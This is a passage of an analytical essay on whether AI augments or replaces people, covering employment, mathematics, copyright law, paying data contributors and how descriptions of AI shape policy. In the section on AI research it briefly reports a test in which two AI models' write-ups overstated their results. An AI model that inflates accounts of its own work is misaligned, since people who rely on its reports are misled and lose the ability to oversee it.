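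In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The same is happening at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Co-founder Jack Clark explains that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

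On these accounts, AI augments senior staff and replaces the juniors who would have joined them. This is a problem for the framing because senior staff start as juniors. 冷眸 points out that newcomers developed judgement by searching, drafting and filling in spreadsheets, which were low-risk tasks, and that employers see that AI can do this work but overlook people's need for the practice. If so, companies that now benefit from experienced people working with AI will eventually run short of them. Whether that matters to the companies depends on whether models have acquired the same judgement by then.

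Customer service may be moving from augmentation to automation. AI first helped call-centre staff by suggesting what to say to customers. Anthropic has since recorded Claude doing a high share of customer service representatives' tasks in automated workflows, including support for payment and billing problems. It thinks these jobs may be more likely to change as AI spreads. The records cover tasks, so they can't show how many jobs employers have cut.

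### Mathematics in 2026

The critic's best example is mathematics, where models went from doing school exercises to settling famous problems within a few years. Mathematics has no customers to delay adoption and requires no physical work, so it may show what happens when the models' capability is the only limit on the speed of automation.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far models have come, and work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they may need little help from people. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written out a complete proof that a computer could check step by step. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude wrote one in 11 days, working largely autonomously.

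By the swap test for joint systems, the 11 days would probably have gone much the same way if other experts had set Claude the same task. Claude relied heavily on earlier mathematicians, as expected from premise 1, but needed little from the people present at the time. The joint description explains who chose the theorem but adds little to explaining how Claude wrote the proof.

Defenders can reply with Collas's view that the product of mathematics is human understanding. When only people proved theorems, counting theorems was a fair measure of understanding, because someone who settled an old conjecture usually understood something new. A model can now supply the proof before anyone has that understanding.

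This is a serious reply. If the aim is for people to understand why a theorem is true, no machine can do the understanding for them, however good it is. But someone can understand a proof without having contributed to it. A mathematician who spends a month learning from a machine's paper is augmented in the sense that she understands more. She hasn't improved the proof, so her progress is no evidence for premise 3 if the measure is theorems. Collas's view in effect measures human understanding instead, and a human-machine pair can beat a machine working alone on that measure because the machine alone doesn't add to anyone's understanding.

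Universities and governments would also have to pay for that measure, and younger mathematicians are not confident that they will. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measured expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Still, students who expect no career may leave before any university cuts a post.

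Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on a paper. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI by late November. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. These are three answers to the question premise 2 raises about where the thinking took place. A hiring committee that reads a paper whose main ideas came from a model has to decide how much the paper reveals about the applicant. If verifying and clarifying earn little credit, people will have less reason to do the work that leads to understanding.

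### Choosing, checking and inventing

Defenders of the framing can point out that people still decide which problems are worth solving, verify the answers and explain them to others. They can add that most work is less like proving a theorem than like running a laboratory, where goals are vague and no program can check the result. AI research is a good test of this reply, because AI companies have the best models, the most expertise in using them and strong reasons to automate.

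By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported these figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), along with the company's finding that its progress had not sped up significantly. A rough calculation suggests how the need for human work might limit the speedup. If every change used to take the same time, and AI saved no time on the 88 in 100 that still needed people, the company would work only about 14 per cent faster. AI surely saves time on those changes too, but waiting for people to steer them can still delay other work. In November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported.

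Inventing a method has proved harder for models than carrying one out. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models' write-ups overstated the results and would have misled a manager who relied on them.

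Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention. This difficulty with the test also suggests a good argument for the framing. Once people publish a method, later models can learn from it, and people can go on to invent another. If models mostly apply what is on record, people will always have a role in extending that record. But models now extend it themselves, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. Anthropic has also had Claude train other models, without supervision, to reduce ten categories of unwanted behaviour, and Claude found a fix that improved the benchmark for all ten. The evidence from AI research supports a human advantage in the hardest kind of invention, but only at a particular date.

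People's role in checking work is also changing. A computer can verify every step of a proof like the one Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because the computer would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a statement takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

Most work has no such checker, so people have to read what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything would take even non-technical employees at Anthropic half of their working week. If the agents doubled their output, it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement. This is new human work that AI created, as a defender of the framing would expect, but it also means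 that people check a shrinking fraction of what the agents do.

McCrory draws a more optimistic lesson from usage data. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he told Axios that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, which makes human direction more valuable. Axios adds that the need for humans is either a bottleneck on the gains from AI or a force multiplier that will keep people employed. The same person can be both. A senior engineer who directs thirty agents multiplies what the company gets from them, but she also limits the company to thirty agents. The company therefore has a reason to pay her well, and also to look for a way to run agents without her.

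### A stage or a lasting division of labour

People still make two kinds of contribution. Some depend on an ability that models lack, such as inventing training methods or keeping a long project on course. Others depend on the purpose of the work, such as deciding what an applicant wants from her career. The objection is much stronger against the first kind.

When humans contribute because they are better than AI at a task, their advantage has tended not to last. Margondai and colleagues cite 2025 figures showing that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research-engineering tasks with a two-hour limit, while humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The human advantage on longer tasks may not be permanent, because the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, measured mostly on software tasks.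 At that rate, going from two hours to 32 takes four doublings, or 28 months.

The need for reliability prolongs people's role but does not necessarily make it permanent. Margondai and colleagues note an estimate that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. If that ratio stays fixed and both lengths double every seven months, AI will reach a given task length at 80 per cent reliability 14 months after reaching it at 50 per cent. Employers need much higher reliability than 80 per cent for unsupervised work, and the lag there is longer and far less certain. Nothing in the data requires the doubling to continue, and if progress slows, the present division of labour might last for decades. Still, a defender who rests the framing on human ability is assuming that a trend that has held for years will stop, and mathematicians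 who made the same assumption at the start of 2026 were proved wrong within months.

DeepMind's 88 per cent is a single measurement, so it can't settle the question. If the figure is still near 88 in two years, with much better models, that would be good evidence that people contribute something other than a temporary advantage in skill. If it falls to 40, the critic will have been right about code. The index can't settle the question either, because although augmentation in chat has hovered around half since 2025, the most autonomous work has moved to other products. Measuring the same work repeatedly, and counting results instead of conversations, would distinguish between the two views better than any figure now available.

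Contributions of the second kind don't depend on people being better than machines. A job applicant has the authority to say no because it is her life, however well a model predicts which jobs would suit her. A hospital patient can refuse a treatment that every model recommends, and citizens can reject a policy that a machine has shown to be efficient. A better model may inform such decisions or manipulate them, but it can't make them for a person unless she, or the law, lets it. Understanding is also a contribution of this kind, for anyone who agrees with Collas about what mathematics is for.

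Progress in AI doesn't weaken the support these contributions give the framing, but that support is narrower than its proponents usually want. The contributions concern the goals of the work, whereas premise 3 concerns how well people and models carry it out. They also take little labour. The applicant can decide in an evening what sort of job she wants, and her agent can act on that decision overnight without any work from a careers adviser, a recruiter or a junior programmer. People would keep the final say in such an economy, but many would still lose their current work.

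## The objection that the framing hides who benefits

The second main objection to the framing is that its two key terms leave out who owns AI and who profits from it. People could keep the final say over what AI does and still receive very little of what it earns. "Collective" describes where a model's knowledge came from, not who owns the model, and "augments humans" doesn't specify which humans. A company could train a model on millions of people's writing, charge those people to use it and keep the profit, and the model would be collective intelligence in the same sense as a free public encyclopedia.

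Critics who argue this way need premise 1 to be true, because nobody would owe earlier job applicants anything if the model's skill hadn't come from them. They object that the word "collective" also suggests something people hold in common, so a reader may infer a shared ownership that nobody has claimed.

### Writers, publishers and grain elevators

Farrell and colleagues raise the problem themselves, arguing that cultural technologies create conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits when the other charges less. Digital copying had already made this conflict severe for local newspapers and academic journals. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to make it worse, because a few companies own systems that process all the available information at once and may be able to "skim the benefits of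 efficiency at the expense of others".

A writer also has less leverage over a developer than over a publisher. She can withhold her next book from a publisher who treats her badly, but a developer that has already trained on her earlier books may not need it.

Summaries can move money between groups even when they are useful to almost everyone. The historian William Cronon describes how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades, which made a national market possible because buyers could trade grain without inspecting each load. The grades also gave an advantage to the owners of the huge warehouses called grain elevators, because they bought from farmers and could then mix grain from different grades.

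Suppose wheat needs a quality score of 80 to count as first grade, which sells for $1.00 a bushel, while second grade sells for $0.90. An elevator owner buys ten bushels scoring 79 as second grade for $9, and one bushel scoring 90 as first grade for $1. Mixed together, the eleven bushels average exactly 80, so he sells them all as first grade for $11. His $1 profit comes from differences in quality within each grade, which didn't affect what the farmers were paid. Many farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and whose unfairness took so long to explain.

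The elevator owner could do this because he handled everyone's grain, while each farmer saw only his own. An AI developer is in a similar position because it has the training data and can see what users ask for, although the model itself keeps no usable record of who wrote what. A job applicant can't find out whether her old cover letter is in the training data, let alone what it is worth. The comparison is too favorable to developers in one respect, since the farmers knew they were selling something and were paid for it.

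### What courts have decided about authors

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models within days of each other. William Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on copyrighted books, and compared the resulting competition to that created by teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria, ruling on a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, rejected that comparison in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He wrote that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one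 person generate countless competing books. He expected training without permission to be illegal in most cases, because a flood of machine-written romances or gardening guides would reduce what authors earn and so their reason to write, a harm he called market dilution.

Meta won anyway. The authors had barely mentioned market dilution and had no evidence of it. They argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria dismissed this as circular because any unlicensed use costs the owner a fee, and counting that fee as harm assumes that the user owed it.

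Chhabria also accepted something close to premise 1. Meta had argued that it used the books only to learn statistical relationships between words. He answered that those relationships are "the product of creative expression", since people express ideas by choosing and ordering words. A language model needs good writing, whereas a search engine for books would work equally well on books full of gibberish. This point favoured the authors, but it belonged to a factor that seldom decides a case.

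The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over how it obtained its books, after Alsup found that it had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them by the time it won final approval in July. The judge rejected objections that this was too little, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports. But the money compensates for piracy, and on Alsup's reasoning, when a developer buys one copy of a book, the author gets only her royalty on that sale, or nothing if the copy is second-hand.

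The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on thousands of Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court opinions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product competed directly with Thomson Reuters' and did not generate text, so the September ruling may not carry over to chatbots. Authors Alliance, an authors' group, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the rule against owning an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Copyright also rewards owners, who may not be the people who did the thinking. In this case, Thomson Reuters owns summaries of opinions that judges wrote.

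Much remains undecided. Both sides regard the combined cases against OpenAI in New York as important. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use, while the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that "robust licensing markets" for training data already exist. Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

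### Raters and labellers

Developers do pay the people who rate answers and label data. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI needed to train a content filter. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said the fee also covered buildings, benefits and other costs. Some workers described lasting distress from what they had read.

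Pay for this kind of work now varies widely. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with doctors, lawyers and other specialists, said in October 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. A lawyer's corrections may well improve a model more than a label on a violent paragraph does. But the gap also reflects what each worker could earn elsewhere, and a Kenyan worker with few other offers has to accept a low wage even if the filter is worth a great deal to the company. These workers knew what they were contributing and agreed to a wage, but consent and payment alone don't make a division of the gains fair.

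### Where the gains go

In the case before Chhabria, Meta estimated that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, about 0.02% of the lower estimate. The estimate is of revenue, not profit, and these models are very expensive to build, so the comparison is better evidence of what Meta could afford than of what it owed.

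A defender of the companies can point out that users often gain more from an invention than its owner does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. An applicant who gets a better job with the help of a free chatbot gains a lot and pays nothing. Whether AI will follow this pattern depends on competition. Free and cheap models push prices down, whereas a company with no close rival could charge the applicant much of what the help is worth.

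AI can help less skilled workers most, as it did in the call-centre study that Agrawal and colleagues discuss. Staff there resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, but the most skilled became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The system had learned partly from recordings of how the best agents handled customers, so the people who supplied most of the knowledge benefited least from the tool, and it made them easier to replace. The phrase "augments workers" is accurate for that call centre, but it leaves out this transfer of knowledge from the most skilled workers to the rest.

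Countries differ even more. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population. The ratio was 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Claude is only one product, and heavy use doesn't guarantee large gains. But a model doesn't augment the thinking of people who can't afford a subscription or a reliable connection, no matter how much writing from their country went into it.

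### The reply that the framing reveals contributors

Proponents can answer that their framing makes these complaints possible. If a chatbot is an autonomous mind that has learned to write, there seems to be no one else to pay, just as nobody pays a novelist's schoolteachers a share of her royalties. Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren relies on that view. Under the proponents' framing, a chatbot's cover letter draws on the work of earlier applicants, whom someone could pay.

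This is a good reply to the charge of concealment, but a weaker reason to think that contributors will do better under the framing. Chhabria's answer to Alsup concerned how many books a model can produce, so a court can protect authors without deciding what kind of thing a model is. A company can also use the idea of a collective source in its own defence.

In a suit over song lyrics, music publishers argued that Anthropic had no justification for copying their lyrics because it had said it had no particular need for them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that a general-purpose model requires nearly all the text on the public web and that lyrics came along as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). At a hearing in late October,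 the judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against the company over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again.

Anthropic accepts premise 1, that the skill comes from everyone, but draws a different conclusion, that it therefore comes from no one in particular. That may even be true of each individual publisher. Whether it should reduce what publishers receive depends on how one measures a contribution.

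### Data dignity and the problem of tracing

Lanier calls his alternative data dignity, the principle that people should stay connected to what others make from their data. In his 2023 essay, he imagines someone asking for an animated film of their children among talking cats, in the style of an oil painting. The system would credit, and perhaps pay, the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers whose work mattered most to the result. He would start with a few exceptional contributors and expand from there.

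The simplest way to trace an answer to its sources is to search the training data for matching passages. This finds copying but misses writers who influenced the reasoning if the answer doesn't repeat their wording. Influence functions can detect such effects, but only approximately. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a given document and see how the answer changes. This is far too expensive to do for every document, and removing one document can change the answer less than random variation between training runs does.

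An expert witness for Meta argued that a single book changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, which was indistinguishable from noise. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj found a much larger effect. They compared models' performance on 12,916 books, some of them in a pirated collection called Books3, and estimated that inclusion raised some models' accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent. The law professor Matthew Sag replies in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this result comes from the study's method and its very narrow test of performance, which was filling in a missing name in a passage. Sag is right that this measures memory of a book more than general ability. But the two figures don't contradict each other, because a gardening guide that barely affects a model's score on a mathematics test may still matter a great deal to someone who asks how that guide says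 to prune a pear tree.

Another difficulty, which better experiments would not remove, is that authors can substitute for one another. Suppose Ana and Ben have each published the same good advice on explaining a gap in employment, and a model needs only one of them in its training data to give a useful answer. Removing Ana's advice leaves the answer just as good, so she seems to have contributed nothing, and the same is true of Ben. But removing both would leave the model without a useful answer, so testing authors one at a time misses the value of what they contributed together.

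The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. For n contributors, the share of person i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and v is the value that a group can produce by itself. If Ana comes first she adds the whole value, and Ben then adds nothing. If Ben comes first, it is the other way round. Each therefore gets one half.

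The company that trains the model also contributes, and including it changes how the value is divided. Suppose the answer is worth $6 and requires the company plus at least one of the two authors. The company completes the answer whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its share is $4. Ana completes it only in the one order where the company comes first and she comes second, so she gets $1, and so does Ben. With 99 interchangeable authors, the company would get 99 per cent and the authors would divide the remaining 1 per cent.

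If Ana and Ben agree to take part together or not at all, there are only two parties, both necessary, so the company gets $3 and the authors get $1.50 each. Ninety-nine authors who did the same would raise their joint share from 1 per cent to half without any change in their writing. The value of one author's data therefore depends partly on how authors are organised, and Meta's 0.06 per cent is the right figure only if every author has to negotiate alone.

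Real authors are rarely perfect substitutes, and the Shapley value is a standard of fairness that no company has to follow. It is also hard to compute, because thirty contributors can form more than a billion groups and an exact calculation would require training a model on each group's work. Combining authors into a few dozen blocs by publisher, profession or genre makes the calculation more manageable and gives them more bargaining power.

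### Ways to share the gains

Proposals for dividing the money differ mainly in how much they ask of this kind of measurement.

| Remedy | Must someone measure each person's contribution? | Does it reach people without valuable copyrights? | Does it change who controls the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual payment | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Collective licensing | Only roughly, to divide the fees | Only if they can organise | No |
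| Tax and dividend | No | Yes | No |
| Publicly owned model | No | As users, but not with money | Yes |

Individual payment works best when an answer relies on an identifiable source, such as a newspaper investigation that the system has just looked up. For most writing on the web, the payments would be too small to matter. If a developer set aside $1 billion a year for a billion writers, they would receive an average of a dollar each, and finding each writer could cost more than that.

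Collective licensing avoids this problem by letting one organisation bargain for many authors, as songwriters' societies do with radio stations. When Meta tried to buy licences for books, it found that individual authors generally held the necessary rights, not publishers, and that no organisation existed to license them collectively. It gave up and used pirated copies. Lanier also expects unions, guilds and similar bodies to bargain for contributors, because one person's contribution gets lost in a giant model. But a group has leverage only if it can refuse, so much depends on whether the courts decide that training is fair use. If it is, the company can use the work of the authors in the example even if they all agree to withhold it. If it isn't, Chhabria thinks companies will find a way to pay, given how much they expect to earn. The people who wrote the cover letters would probably still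 get nothing, because they have no guild.

A tax on AI companies would reach them. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, regardless of who found the oil. But the payments could be disappointing. A 5 per cent levy on Meta's ten-year forecast, shared equally among 340 million Americans, would give each of them between $7 and $21 a year. Replacing a lost salary would take many companies of that size or a much higher rate. An equal dividend also wouldn't encourage anyone to write the next gardening guide, which is the problem that worried Chhabria, and it would leave out the Kenyan labellers again if only Americans received it.

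Public ownership addresses control rather than income. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model that anyone can inspect or adapt. A government that owned a leading model could offer it free to every job applicant and publish what went into it. But the government would have to pay for training, and it could still use the model to replace its own clerks. Citizens under a repressive government might have good reason to prefer a private owner.

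In 1871 Illinois put grain inspection under public officials and limited what grain elevators could charge for storage, which helped farmers who neither owned the elevators nor shared in their profits. A comparable law for AI would give a public inspector access to developers' training data and records of use. Authors, raters and job applicants could then find out how much a model relies on their work before they negotiate a price for it.

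## Whether the way AI is described changes what gets built

Legislators will give an inspector access to training data only if they think the data explains something about the model. If they think of a chatbot as an artificial mind, they may want to license it or switch it off instead. Premise 4 is a general claim of this kind, that whether AI augments or replaces people depends on how people describe, design and govern it. Hardly anyone doubts that design and law make some difference, but the effect of descriptions is much less obvious. Descriptions would have to change what people believe about AI, those beliefs would have to change what companies build or governments require, and those products and laws would have to change what happens to workers and users.

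An effect can shrink a great deal along such a chain. In a simple linear model, the total effect is the product of the effects at each link. If there are three links, each with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, then a change of one standard deviation in the description changes the outcome by only 0.027 standard deviations. Averages can mislead, though, because one chief executive's belief may matter more than the same belief in a thousand members of the public.

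### What metaphors do to an audience

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities each rose by about half a point, while ratings of physiological ones hardly changed.

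Trust followed a different pattern. People who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more (4.77) than people who saw the companion video (4.31), so describing models as tools instead of companions might make users less careful. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues had 604 people answer factual questions with help from a fictitious model whose answers sometimes contained contradictions. One answer included the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there is completely banned. Participants who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept such answers.

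Sometimes a system's label matters much less than its task. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested different names for software that makes decisions about employees. When the software evaluated people's work, calling it an "algorithm" raised fairness ratings by 0.72 points compared with using the study's baseline term. But under the baseline term, people rated software that assigned work 2.61 points fairer than software that evaluated it.

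*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) isolated the effect of the metaphor. Participants read a metaphor that made a chatbot sound more or less warm and competent, then planned a trip with what they thought was that chatbot. A person typed the replies in every condition. Participants judged the system more favourably after a metaphor that suggested low competence, probably because it then exceeded their expectations. But metaphors of high competence made people keener to try it, which gives companies a reason to promise a brilliant partner even if the product later disappoints users.

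None of these experiments measured views on policy. The usual evidence that metaphors affect those views comes from research on crime. In that research, summarised in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), people who read about crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a beast. Cheng and colleagues also collected nearly 12,000 Americans' own metaphors for AI. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI sound, accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in trust. But someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the survey can't establish that the metaphor came first.

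### Who gets the blame

In an experiment by Epstein and colleagues, cited in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), people held an AI system more responsible for a painting if they had read about the system as an agent rather than a tool. Blame can also depend on what the AI did. In one pair of scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame for the AI was 74 out of 100 when it carried out the harmful act and 26 when the human did. In another pair, swapping their roles made no significant difference.

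Blaming an AI can harm people, because a court can't make it pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. When they could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, 36 per cent gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated.

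Even a small shift in blame can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose someone suffers a $100,000 injury and a juror moves one percentage point of blame from the AI to her. Under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, she loses $1,000. Under contributory negligence, she gets nothing if she is even partly at fault. The experiment did not test whether calling the AI a tool would have prevented the shift in blame. A legislature can also address the problem directly, whatever jurors think AI is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover their full entitlement from any party that deployed or used the AI carelessly.

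### Alien minds and superhuman machines

Lanier makes the strongest claim that descriptions of AI affect what people can do about it. Treating AI as an alien intelligence "reduces our choices and has a way of paralysing us", he told UnHerd. He argues that people who see AI as an alien can't tell which regulation would help or even how to define harm, while those who see it as a mash-up of human work can trace its output, pay contributors and explain its failures. He compares AI to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-correction software contributed to two fatal crashes. He blames the crashes on the circumstances surrounding the software, including poor pilot training and information Boeing withheld.

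Lanier's interviewer suggested that his view was a comforting way to talk about something people might not control. Lanier replied that it is less comforting than the mystical view, because it demands much more work from engineers and regulators, whereas the mystical view lets people sit back in awe. The history of AI policy doesn't fit that last claim very well. The 2023 open letter, which Lanier refused to sign because he thought it mystified the technology, made a concrete demand for a pause in AI development. People who fear an alien mind have asked for pauses and safety tests rather than the tracing and payment that Lanier wants.

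In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling a fast problem-solver "superhuman" treats problem-solving as the whole of being human and leaves out feeling, empathy and moral intelligence. People who talk this way may come to value human judgement less and give it up more easily. Vallor put this objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warns legislators about losing control of superhuman AI. She agrees with him that powerful AI needs much better governance, but thinks people can argue for it without using the word "superhuman".

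The word "superhuman" is accurate for chess, and now for some mathematics, though Vallor is right that being better than any person at chess doesn't make a system more than a person. A hospital that knows its model outperforms its doctors at diagnosis needs to be able to say so. The loss of respect for human judgement that Vallor fears is plausible, but detecting it would take long-term studies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, also concludes that controlled and long-term research is still needed.

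### The Turing Trap and worker-friendly AI

In his 2022 essay on the Turing Trap, Brynjolfsson argues that the way AI is described has influenced what gets built. Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for people, and many researchers have treated imitating people as the goal of AI ever since. Brynjolfsson argues that as machines come closer to matching workers' abilities, employers can replace those workers more easily, and the workers can demand less pay or political influence. Workers keep more bargaining power when machines do things that no person can do. He also considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their day. They would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but none of the later inventions that account for most of modern prosperity.

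The ideal of imitation is only part of his explanation. Managers often find it easier to replace a worker in an existing process than to redesign the process, and American tax law favours capital over labour. These incentives would remain even if people stopped describing AI as an artificial mind.

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose changing the incentives. They want the United States to tax employment and equipment equally, limit the surveillance of workers, and fund research on technology that complements people. They also propose a government centre of AI expertise, which could advise on whether tools that supposedly complement staff are good enough for public schools and health programmes.

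Suppose a careers service can pay an adviser $100 to revise letters or buy software that does it for $110, and taxes add 25 per cent to wages but 5 per cent to software. The adviser then costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the service chooses the software even though it costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would reverse the choice, but only if the software costs between $100 and about $119 before tax. If its price fell to $20, the adviser would still be far more expensive under equal rates. Equal rates remove a bias towards automation, but they don't make people competitive at tasks that machines do cheaply.

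### Testing people and AI together

Developers also respond to benchmarks, most of which test a model alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the task together. This could change which model ranks first. For example, one model might judge 92 of 100 job applications correctly alone but 90 with a recruiter, while another judges 85 alone but 93 with the same recruiter.

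But a joint test wouldn't necessarily reward augmentation. A model that gets 99 right alone will also score 99 with a recruiter who approves everything. Evaluators could reward the gain over the model alone, but then a developer could improve its result by making the model worse. If the second model's score alone fell from 85 to 80 and its joint score stayed at 93, its gain would rise from 8 to 13. Evaluators would therefore have to publish both the separate and joint scores. They would also need to pay many people to participate, because a result from skilled recruiters may not hold for beginners.

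### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has made human participation its stated mission. Its July 2026 manifesto, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, argues, in terms that resemble Hayek's, that no central model can absorb the knowledge that makes a restaurant or shop work, because that knowledge is local, changes constantly and is partly impossible to write down. The manifesto accepts that AI can advance alone in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. In other fields, it argues, AI should learn continuously from the people who do the work, and organisations should own models they have shaped themselves. It says that different roads lead to different futures and that "we get to choose which one to take".

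Several of the company's products fit this description. Its Tinker platform lets customers adjust a model's weights. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* presents a system that handles speech and video in slices of 200 milliseconds, so that a person can interrupt it or show it something while it works. The company argues that people get pushed out of work with AI "because the interface has no room for them". The system took its turn in conversation after 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for one of OpenAI's models. The faster response improves the interface, but it doesn't establish that people do better work with the system.

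Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced an open-weights model as a base for customers to adapt. In one demonstration, the model builds a web app for job applications, and an agent then fills out the form from a saved profile. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes the next model, released in November, as more capable "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it scored 46 per cent on a test of automation, up from its predecessor's 5. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) then announced a version that runs on a laptop and is also best at long agentic tasks.

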